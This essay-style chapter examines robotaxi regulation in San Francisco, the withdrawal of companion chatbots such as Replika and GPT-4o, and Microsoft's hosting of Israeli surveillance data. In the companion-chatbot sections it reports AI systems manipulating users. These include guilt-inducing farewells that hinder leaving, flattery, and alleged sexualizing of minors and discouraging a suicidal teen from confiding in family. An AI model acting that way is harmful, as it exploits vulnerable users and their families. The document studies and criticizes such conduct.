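Unlike Amsterdam's city government, which imposed the risk, San Francisco's was one of the objectors. California decides where driverless taxis may operate, and in August 2023 it allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire chief and transport agencies had wanted limits. Within eleven weeks the state ordered Cruise off the road. Waymo kept operating, and by its own figures its cars now injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

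Each company was both developer and deployer. Their cars affected passengers, pedestrians, bus riders, people waiting for an ambulance and people who drove for a living. Many of these people had never ordered a robotaxi.

### Two state permits and no local one

A company needs permits from two state agencies to sell driverless rides in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars can drive safely, and on which roads, at what hours and in what weather they may operate. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses the taxi service and reviews the company's plan for protecting passengers. Cities don't issue permits for the service.

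Los Angeles asked the CPUC to let cities decide how many cars could operate and where. In *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which approved Waymo's service, the commission said it would not delegate its authority "through its rulemaking or otherwise", but that cities could enforce traffic law. San Francisco replied that it lacked the tools to do so because its police had no driver to ticket.

San Francisco asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to keep robotaxis out of downtown and off the streets at rush hour, and to let the fleets grow only in steps. It also wanted the companies to publish performance data for at least 30 days of public review before each expansion. CPUC staff ruled that the city's request was not a valid protest, because a protest may not rest purely on policy objections or reopen an earlier decision. The commission discussed the request anyway but declined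 to limit hours or fleet size, reasoning that the DMV had already approved driving throughout the city at all times.

The DMV had judged the cars and the CPUC had judged the passenger plan, but neither had to decide the city's main question, which was whether its streets and emergency services could cope with hundreds of robotaxis. Anyone could comment, but no stage of the procedure allowed that question to change the result.

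### The vote and the evidence before it

The commissioners approved both companies by three votes to one on 10 August, after six and a half hours of public comment (Ionescu, 2023, *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns*). According to the commission's press release that day (CPUC, 2023), both companies could already offer free driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise could also charge for rides at night in parts of the city. The vote removed the limits on fares, which gave both companies a commercial reason to expand.

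Three days earlier, Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson had told the commission that her staff filed 55 written reports of driverless cars interfering with emergency work. Cars had blocked fire stations, forced fire engines to back out of streets, driven into emergency scenes and run over hoses. Waymo testified that retrieving a stranded car took ten minutes on average, and Nicholson pointed out that a fire can double in size in one minute. The city had also logged almost 600 incidents of all kinds between June 2022 and June 2023, according to its 2023 filing, *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144*.

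This evidence had gaps. The log covered both companies, and the city had acknowledged in January that most of the incidents it had documented by then did not involve Waymo, though it could not tell whether Waymo drove better or just drove less. The CPUC dismissed the city's reports about Waymo as "anecdotes" and called for systematic data. But the CPUC's rules did not require the companies to report or even count such incidents, so the city depended on what firefighters, bus drivers and passers-by happened to report. It is unreasonable to reject people's evidence as unsystematic when only the company could have collected anything better.

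The commission had a stronger case against the city's crash statistics. San Francisco had calculated that Waymo's cars were in more injury crashes per mile than the average human driver. The calculation apparently used two collisions in about 1.9 million miles, and the city compared that rate with a national average. But many more crashes happen per mile on city streets than in the country as a whole. Waymo later estimated that human drivers in San Francisco would have been in about 13 injury crashes over that distance. In one of the two collisions, another car had hit the Waymo from behind.

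But both cars had test drivers on board, so their record was weak evidence of whether driverless cars were safe. John Reynolds, a commissioner and former Cruise lawyer, voted for approval but conceded that the state did not yet have the data to compare robotaxis with human drivers.

Disabled people were on both sides of the dispute. The 38 responses supporting Waymo's application included letters from the American Council of the Blind, the Blinded Veterans Association and United Cerebral Palsy, along with Mothers Against Drunk Driving and a toy charity run by San Francisco firefighters. A driverless car can let a blind person travel alone without depending on a stranger. But the Mayor's Office of Disability joined the city's protest. Other disability advocates told the commission they were interested in the cars but worried that no rule required wheelchair access, and asked whether the software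 would recognize disabled pedestrians.

The proportionality principle would give all of these people more influence than a resident who merely found the cars annoying, but they could still disagree. A blind office worker and a wheelchair user may have equally large stakes in a taxi service that only one of them can board. The commission could have reduced the conflict by requiring accessible vehicles, an option that a count of letters for and against would not have revealed.

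### What Cruise left out

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). Its sensors had not detected her underneath.

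Cruise spoke to three regulators the next day, and none of them got a full account.

- The DMV saw a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise did not mention that it had moved again. The DMV learned this from another agency and received the complete footage on 13 October.
- A Cruise employee telephoned the CPUC and left out the dragging. The commission received the full video on 19 October, two weeks after asking for footage, as CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) records.
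- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, received the full video that same day, although technical problems had kept the crucial part from playing in a meeting. But Cruise's written report omitted the dragging, and so did a follow-up report ten days after the crash.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, effective immediately. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In a blog post the same day, Cruise claimed to have "proactively shared information" with all three agencies.

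The CPUC later fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days (Carrier Management, 2024). NHTSA fined it $1.5 million. In a criminal case, Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). General Motors, which owned Cruise, gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024.

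The argument that companies should defer to lawful government depends on the government knowing what it is permitting. A company that withholds evidence from the regulator cannot cite the regulator's permission as a reason for residents to accept the risk. By withholding evidence, Cruise also gave residents a good reason to distrust it, one that no crash rate could have shown.

The DMV acted after one collision, which a human driver had started, without calculating a crash rate. The collision showed that a Cruise car could fail to notice a person trapped beneath it, and every car running the same software might make the same mistake, though one collision could not show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than other cars. An expert agency therefore had a sound reason to react to a single horrible event, which ordinary people are often criticized for doing.

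### Waymo's record since then

Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 82 million of them in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company publishes its crash rates beside estimates for human drivers in the same places. These are the San Francisco figures from Waymo's *Safety Impact* page, in crashes per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
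|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.39 | −94% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.32 | 1.93 | −84% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.06 | 1.13 | −95% |

Across the five areas where it publishes results, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed articles. Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, and in 2025 extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that federal rules require, and human crashes from police records for the same counties, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes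 to account for the estimated 32% that are not reported to the police. That adjustment is uncertain, but without it the human rate in San Francisco would still be almost seven times Waymo's.

Some other evidence depends less on Waymo's method. Swiss Re, an insurer working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. It found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars, as summarized in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have, without needing mileage figures. Its findings are consistent with Waymo's studies but cannot show how often either kind of car crashes.

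The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the figures do not show that Waymo is safer than a sober professional. Waymo says that nobody publishes the data needed to compare it with taxi drivers. Deaths are too rare to judge separately. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 80 million miles, so at that rate one would expect only three or four over the distance Waymo has driven.

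A rate per mile also doesn't measure how many miles people travel. A Waymo trip replaces a more dangerous one if the passenger would otherwise have driven, but it puts another car on the road if she would have taken the bus. The total number of injuries therefore falls by less than the table suggests, though probably still by a lot.

### Mistaken fears and reasonable objections

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied why the public often fears what experts consider safe. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he described experiments in which people rated dozens of hazards, including nuclear power and bicycles. Two groups of qualities explained much of how the public saw them. The first, which he called dread, combined lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The second was how new, invisible or poorly understood a hazard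 was. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed annual deaths much more closely.

A robotaxi has many of the qualities that raise perceived risk. It was new to almost everyone in 2023, and a pedestrian can neither control it nor catch the driver's eye. (News coverage can add to the fear, which is a separate question.)

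The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that governments should not simply follow such fears. People who picture a vivid harm tend to ignore how unlikely it is, and a government that shares their fear may leave them exposed to a greater danger. He thought officials should respect people's values but correct their factual mistakes, which in practice means relying heavily on statistics. The Cruise crash was horrifying, but if a city bans robotaxis because of it and people go back to driving, more pedestrians will probably get hurt. By Waymo's figures, its cars were in 87 fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have been.

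Replying to Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues argued that what looks like a miscalculation often expresses a view about how people should live together, and that experts who correct it may be overruling a value. Slovic's results partly support this, because what he called dread included the unfair distribution of risks and benefits. A low death rate cannot disprove someone's view that a risk is unfair, because that view is a claim about justice.

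In San Francisco, one might support that claim by comparing robotaxis with human drivers. Drivers expose one another to similar risks, and a reckless driver can lose his licence or go to prison. A company that runs a fleet for profit exposes pedestrians, without asking them, to a risk that its owners elsewhere do not share. On this view, people can reasonably resent the risk even if it is small.

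The objector's complaint supports demands that the company compensate people it injures, report its failures and answer to someone residents can reach. It is a weaker reason to ban the cars, because a ban would expose other pedestrians, who may not share the objector's resentment, to more dangerous drivers.

One way to tell whether an objection rests on a factual mistake or on values is to ask objectors what they would think if the cars never crashed. A parent who fears that a robotaxi will hit her child would presumably drop her objection, so Waymo's safety record should matter a lot to her. A taxi driver would object even more, because such cars would replace him sooner.

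### What the crash figures leave out

Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car. Its figures therefore exclude cases where a robotaxi blocks a fire engine without contact, regardless of how long the engine is delayed.

If the rates in the table hold for all of Waymo's Bay Area miles, its cars have been in about 30 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have been. Delays to blocked fire engines and ambulances would have had to do a similar amount of harm to cancel that benefit. This seems unlikely, but nobody has systematically counted the delays or followed what happened to the patients. The fire chief's objection was a factual claim about harm, and it should have been tested against data when she made it.

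Many robotaxis can also fail at once. Cities Today reported that Cruise cars stalled in San Francisco the day after the vote, and that the company blamed overloaded mobile networks near a concert. In December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo suspended its service after many of its cars stopped in the streets. Human drivers make more mistakes, but they rarely all make the same mistake within an hour. An average over years doesn't show these simultaneous failures, which matter most in an earthquake or a large fire, when the streets must stay clear.

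California eventually acted on part of the city's complaint. Under a 2024 law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue notices of traffic violations to the companies. Emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. This is a better division of power than either side wanted in 2023. The state still decides whether the cars may operate, so one city cannot deny blind passengers a service or keep more dangerous human drivers on the road. But firefighters can now order the cars away, and they know when a street must be clear.

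The loss of driving jobs is harder to settle this way. Drivers have a great deal at stake, and better software will not reduce the harm to them. Some would answer that the state should compensate or retrain drivers instead of preserving work that injures more people. That is a fair answer if the state actually does it. The CPUC's four goals for its robotaxi programme concerned passenger safety, access, transport options and emissions, and none mentioned drivers.

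Where robotaxis still face resistance, opponents have often focused on jobs and on who decides, and Waymo's crash record doesn't address either concern. In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance, supported by the Teamsters union, that would require a human safety operator in every driverless car. In February 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal, opposed by drivers' groups, to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City.

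In the autumn of 2025, a Waymo killed KitKat, a popular neighbourhood cat in San Francisco. Human drivers kill many cats, so the public grief might look like the kind of overreaction that Sunstein warned about. Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, responded to the death by calling for county voters to decide whether driverless cars could operate there. Someone could think the cat's death is a poor reason to ban the cars and still think that voters should have a say.

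### Preferences that change with experience

Opinion in San Francisco seems to have shifted towards robotaxis. Polls by GrowSF, a local political group, found that fewer than half of the city's voters supported them in 2023 and about two-thirds did in 2025. GrowSF is not an ideal pollster because it favours robotaxis itself. The available services had also changed between the polls, since Cruise had stopped operating and Waymo had built up a much longer safety record. The increase may therefore partly reflect a preference for Waymo over Cruise, as well as changed views of driverless cars in general.

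If people's views of a technology often change once they have lived with it, an early poll is a poor basis for either a permanent ban or an irreversible approval. This favours what San Francisco had asked for, a small deployment that grows in stages and that the authorities can stop. Residents then learn what the cars are like, and the regulator learns which fears were justified, while mistakes remain small. The suspension of Cruise showed that a regulator can reverse a deployment in a day when it controls the permit and the public does not yet depend on the service.

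By Waymo's figures, its cars had about six fewer injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco than human drivers. A staged rollout that reduced Waymo's driving by five million miles would therefore have led to about 30 more injury crashes, if people had driven those miles instead. But the commissioners did not have these figures in August 2023, and a staged rollout would also have held back Cruise. They could have limited both fleets at first and let each grow as its record improved.

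A serious objection to relying on later approval is that deployment can produce the acceptance that then seems to justify it. People get used to the cars, passengers reorganize their lives around the service, and the company gains customers who will defend it and money to lobby with. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described how people adjust their wishes to what they can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Residents who have no power to remove the cars may similarly stop minding them. If a company could count on this, it could override any objection and wait for the polls to improve.

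Some people change their minds for other reasons, and some of these changes can be checked. A resident who feared for pedestrians in 2023 and has since seen the injury figures has learned something, while one who says only that the cars are here to stay may have given up. Pollsters could ask people why they changed their minds and report separately on those who have never ridden in a robotaxi. Before the trial begins, the regulator could also set conditions for ending it, such as a certain number of blocked emergency vehicles, so that neither the company nor a more tolerant public can change them later.

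Even a careful poll can miss the people robotaxis hurt most. A taxi driver who moves to Sacramento because he can no longer make a living will not be in the next survey of San Francisco voters, and support for the cars will look slightly higher because he has left.

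## Companion chatbots, where users want more than regulators or developers allow

With companion chatbots, the people most exposed to the risk want the product and the authorities are more cautious, unlike in San Francisco, where city officials objected to a risk that the state had approved. A companion chatbot plays a lasting character, such as a friend or a girlfriend, and remembers what the user has told it. The company that develops it usually runs it too. It mainly affects its users, but also their parents, partners and children.

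In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 American adults, 14% had talked to an AI for companionship and 69% would not consider it. A public vote on these products would mostly reflect the views of people who would lose nothing from a ban. Much of the evidence about what users want comes from their reactions when a company removes something they use.

### Replika and the Italian order

Replika is a companion app made by the San Francisco company Luka. On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, according to *Italian DPA Clamps Down on ‘Replika’, An AI Conversational Agent*. Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns* reports that the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block users who said they were underage. The Garante also warned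 that an app that intervenes in people's moods could endanger children and the emotionally fragile. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million.

Luka responded by tightening its age checks and removing erotic role play for all users worldwide, as De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) recount in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. The Garante's order concerned children and Italians, but adults elsewhere also lost a feature they had paid for. Roughly half of all users were in a romantic relationship with their Replika. The chatbot now answered their advances with "let's change the subject". Users on Reddit described heartbreak, and moderators posted links to suicide hotlines. Seven weeks later, Luka let anyone who had joined before February restore the old version.

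Some users had wanted the feature removed. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika reviews, found 23 complaints about role play, including one from a self-declared minor whom the chatbot kept sexualizing.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the distress by collecting 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 in 3,072 (0.13%) to 63 in 9,721 (0.65%). Negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update.

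These figures show that many people who post about Replika were upset, but not how many users suffered. The software that classified the posts also made mistakes. Two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled as sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 attributed it to losing their Replika.

An experiment gives better evidence of cause. The researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn, on a scale of 0 to 100. Those who imagined their companion staying the same averaged 8.5, and those who imagined it turning cold averaged 50.6. The average for a cold companion fell to 39.0 when the imagined update let users return to the old version. People may misjudge how they would feel, but the forum posts suggest that the reaction is at least partly real.

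### OpenAI's two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI never sold GPT-4o as a companion, but some ChatGPT users grew attached to the model, which was warm and flattering. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, though no regulator had asked it to. Paying customers protested, and the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored GPT-4o only for subscribers.

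OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed time to move their creative work and preferred its style and warmth. It had since given newer models more personality and let users adjust their warmth. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would allow a focus on the models most people used.

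The 0.1% figure is a weak argument. If it is a share of all users, the total includes everyone on the free plan, who could not choose GPT-4o. It also amounts to many people in a service this large, 100,000 for every 100 million users. Nor does it measure how much each of them stands to lose.

OpenAI gave no safety reason in its announcement, although by then it faced lawsuits over GPT-4o's conversations with people who had since killed themselves. Safety may not have influenced the decision, but if it did, users never had the chance to respond to OpenAI's actual reasoning.

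### Rules for minors that reached adults

In October 2025, Character.AI, a service where people talk to characters that other users have made, announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. It limited them to two hours a day until then and left the feature available to adults.

China's rules also treat minors and adults differently. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and need a guardian's consent to offer children under 14 any other human-like service. Adults may have virtual partners, but the provider may not excessively cater to them, induce dependence or damage their real relationships. When a user shows signs of excessive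 dependence, the provider must remind them that the content is AI-generated and, after every two consecutive hours, of how long they have used the service.

The two-hour rule may target the wrong habit. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults' dependence on chatbots, found that the groups it compared differed in how often they used chatbots, but not significantly in how long each session lasted.

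Several large companies went further than the rules required. ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao, all general-purpose chatbots, switched off custom characters for everyone, and a companion app owned by NetEase Cloud Music closed. But ByteDance kept a separate character app, Maoxiang, open to adults who verified their identity, according to Superinteressante's *49 mil contas deletadas*. Companion chatbots for adults therefore remained lawful. The companies probably decided that the feature wasn't worth the risk of breaking a vague ban on "excessively" pleasing users. Fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is trivial for firms of this size, but regulators can also shut a service down.

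One Doubao user wrote that her AI lover was her "spiritual pillar", The Straits Times reported in *‘Like my lover’*. Others welcomed milder limits. A student who spent several hundred yuan on companion subscriptions told Global Times, in *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions* (2026), that the new reminders kept her from losing track of time. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in finding satisfied users, but her view is plausible, since people who want to keep a product may also want help using it less.

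### What is known about the risk

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, which gives these headcounts:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
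| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups may overlap, and OpenAI cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's problems. In an American government survey, about 1.4% of adults reported having made a suicide plan in 2023, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal users. Still, OpenAI's figures show how many people a product change might reach at a dangerous moment.

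Some families argue in court that chatbots contributed to their children's suicides. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself, alleging that its chatbot had drawn him into a sexualized and emotionally dependent relationship. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury ruled on her claims. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

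Controlled studies have found much milder effects. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. Other research finds benefit and harm in the same people. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a review, mentions users whom researchers called "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher on problematic use.

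The trials and the families' lawsuits are compatible, because the average user may be fine even if a few are gravely harmed. If a chatbot gravely harmed one user in a thousand, a trial of 183 people would probably include nobody who suffered that harm.

### Mill's argument for leaving adults alone

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that her own good is not a sufficient reason. Philosophers use the word "paternalism" for interfering with a person's choices for her own good. Mill opposed it partly because he thought people know their own circumstances best, so outsiders will often misjudge what is good for them.

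Zhao Wei, a 19-year-old law student, cried when she learned that Doubao would shut down the chatbot boyfriend she had created. According to elDiarioAR's *China 'rompe' con la IA y prohíbe los chatbots emocionales*, she told reporters that she didn't usually talk to her friends about things like a teacher's scolding, because they had problems of their own. Officials in Beijing don't know Zhao or her friends, and her good may not be their main concern. Nancy Dai, of the City University of Hong Kong, suggested in the same article that the government may also worry that satisfying chatbots will discourage marriage and childbearing. Mill's argument is most persuasive here, since a woman who stays single harms nobody by not having children.

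It applies less directly to developers. A company that stops selling something, like a bookshop that stops stocking romances, coerces nobody. But Luka had sold lifetime subscriptions for $299.99 and advertised a companion who was "always here to listen and talk". Users' claim against such a company rests less on their liberty than on the company having encouraged them to rely on its product.

Mill also treated sellers differently from buyers. He thought that adults should be free to drink, but that dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness justified restricting the dealers. A companion app also earns more from users who cannot leave. In a 2025 study of 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps, De Freitas and two colleagues found that the chatbots answered more than a third of them with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for going. China's rules forbid providers to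 obstruct a user's exit in this way, and Mill could have supported that restriction without agreeing that anyone should take away Zhao's chatbot boyfriend.

### Whether the product created the preference

A user's wish for a chatbot arguably deserves less weight if the chatbot produced the wish. The wish may also be what Elster called an adaptive preference, formed because users have settled for what they can get.

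Some companion users seem to fit this description. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) analyses posts by users, many of whom turned to AI because they felt isolated or had too little support from other people. But their isolation is a poor argument for taking the chatbot away, because they would lose the one source of support they could reach without gaining any human company.

A different worry about the product itself is that the seller creates the preference for it. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those assigned to have personal conversations, preference for talking to humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Because the participants had not picked the topic, the shift was not simply due to people who already preferred AI seeking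 it out. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that such support was better only for people who had chosen it, but shifted preferences even in those who had not.

This is evidence that chatbots shape what people want, but it does not show that the new preference is mistaken. Someone who finds it easier to discuss her divorce with a chatbot than with her friends may be judging her friends accurately.

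People's pasts shape all their preferences, and even the wish for human company owes something to upbringing. An official who can dismiss any wish he dislikes as manufactured never has to listen to anyone. Mill argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that women seemed to accept their position because society had raised them to, but his remedy was to open the professions and the vote to them and see what they chose. The same approach to chatbots would mean offering lonely people more alternatives before overruling them.

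A developer can also test the objection. Elster noted that a merely adaptive preference tends to reverse when a person's options change, whereas one that comes from learning persists. The developer could remove the guilt-inducing farewells, invite users to take a month off, and then ask them again what they want. Users who still want their companion have a strong claim to be taken at their word. If most users lose interest, the developer's engagement figures were a poor measure of what people valued.

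### Minors, people in crisis and their families

Mill exempted children from his principle, so Character.AI's limit on minors doesn't conflict with it. Such limits still have drawbacks. A 16-year-old in Henan province told Global Times that he had sometimes used Doubao when he had problems and didn't know whom to talk to, and that he stopped after the shutdown. Global Times also reported that some minors had already got around the new age checks. These are reasons to improve the checks and find the boy someone to talk to, not to lift the limits, since a 14-year-old can hardly judge what a virtual girlfriend will do to him.

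Adults in crisis are a harder case. Mill thought a passer-by could rightly seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man did not want to fall into the river. A chatbot that interrupts a suicidal user and directs her to help does something similar. The case for overriding her preferences weakens once the immediate danger has passed.

Dependence is a reason both to restrict how companion chatbots work and to withdraw them slowly. Some of the people most attached to a chatbot will be in crisis on the day the company removes it, and the company may not know which ones.

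Families bear part of the harm, and parents who might lose a child have as much at stake as anyone except the child, so under the proportionality principle they deserve a large say. China's rules give parents of minors such a say through measures that include safety alerts, summaries of use and the power to block particular characters. The relatives of adults have a weaker claim. Mill held that a man who drinks away his family's money deserves punishment for failing his family, not for drinking. By the same reasoning, a husband who neglects his children for a chatbot wrongs them, and his wife has a serious complaint about the neglect, but that does not give her a veto over the software.

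China's rules require the provider to notify a guardian or emergency contact when an adult user's life is in danger. This might save the user, but it might also teach other users not to mention suicide to the chatbot. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Families also have something to lose if a chatbot disappears. De Freitas and colleagues note that in earlier research, some Replika users reported that the app had reduced their suicidal thoughts. This evidence is self-reported, but so is much of the evidence of harm. A company that cites bereaved families as a reason to withdraw a chatbot should also consider the families of people the chatbot may have helped.

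### What a developer owes users it overrules

None of this gives users a permanent right to the product. A developer may conclude that a feature is too dangerous, and sometimes the law requires the developer to remove it. But the developer still owes something to people it encouraged to depend on the product.

A developer that withdraws or restricts a companion chatbot should warn users in time. Replika's users got no notice. OpenAI gave 15 days before GPT-4o's final retirement, Doubao gave 12, and Qwen began disabling human-like characters six days after its announcement, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's rules require providers to give notice before ending a service but, according to Latham & Watkins' summary, set no minimum period. Two weeks is short for someone who has talked to the same character every day for two years.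 An urgent danger to children can justify cutting them off at once, but it is not a reason to cut off verified adults the same day.

Users also need a way to take their data and characters with them. Doubao lets them export their data until mid-October 2026 and move characters to Maoxiang. But Soha's *Người dùng Trung Quốc đau buồn khi chia tay 'người tình AI'* describes a woman who had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a chatbot modelled on her former boyfriend. She moved her data and then paid for another copy elsewhere, but neither felt the same. Closing the feature to new users first is gentler. Luka did this by accident when it restored erotic role play only for people who had already joined. This approach protects those who rely on the feature while their number shrinks.

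*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) goes further and proposes constraints on changing a companion's personality without the user's consent. This seems right for commercial redesigns, but it would also let each user block a safety repair, including a user whose companion is encouraging him to starve himself.

The developer should give its real reasons. ByteDance attributed the Doubao shutdown to "product function adjustments" and didn't tell users that a new law was the reason or that the law still permitted adult companions. A user who knew both facts could have complained to the government about the law and to ByteDance about being too cautious.

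Finally, users need a way to be heard before a developer decides. OpenAI reversed itself within a day in August 2025, but it was responding to customers who could cancel their subscriptions. Chinese users organized rights groups only after Doubao announced the shutdown. China's rules require providers to accept complaints and respond by a stated deadline. This helps users with a grievance about the service, but it comes too late for those whose companion the company has decided to delete. A developer could instead consult current users, former users, and relatives while the plan can still change, then publish which objections it accepted and why it rejected the rest.

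## Microsoft, Israeli military surveillance and people with no vote

An Israeli intelligence unit kept an archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Unlike companion-app users, who knew which company to complain to, these Palestinians did not know the archive existed, and nearly all of them have no vote in Israel. Microsoft supplied the Azure cloud platform and the AI services that ran on it, and the Israeli military was the deployer. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off part of the service, apparently without asking any Palestinian what it should do.

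### A million calls an hour

The *Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian publication *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew outlet *Local Call* revealed the archive on 6 August 2025. They had interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and obtained internal Microsoft documents. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* traces the project to a wave of stabbings and car attacks in 2015, many by teenagers unknown to the security services. Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, wanted a way to predict such attacks. An officer who served under him described his solution as "tracking everyone, all the time".

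The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. In late 2021 Sariel met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and won his support for a separate area within Azure, which let the unit store the calls of millions of people. Its staff spoke of "a million calls an hour".

By July 2025, according to the leaked documents, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. If it were all phone calls, that would be about 36 hours for each of the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. The true figure is probably lower, because other army units also used Azure and the reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

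Three intelligence sources said that the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it found "the excuse" in the archive. Several sources also insisted that the project had "saved Israeli lives" by preventing attacks. Outsiders cannot check the harm or the benefit, but both accounts come from people who knew the system firsthand, and both may be true.

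### Two reviews of the same company records

In early 2025, according to Fortune, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, and that the military's use of commercial AI products had grown nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In May, after a first review that included interviews with dozens of employees, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli Ministry of Defense had broken its terms of service. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

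Some Microsoft employees did not believe this and, under the name No Azure for Apartheid, demanded that the company cut its ties to Israel and pay reparations to Palestinians. One employee interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth anniversary celebration in April 2025, and the company later fired that employee and another protester, according to TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services*. An engineer shouted at Nadella during a speech in May. In August, protesters camped at the headquarters in Redmond and got into the office of Brad Smith, the company's president. Microsoft fired two employees over the office protest, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*.

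On 15 August, nine days after the investigation appeared, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The review found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. But neither Microsoft nor its lawyers looked at what the ministry had stored, because the company considers its customers' content private. They relied on Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages.

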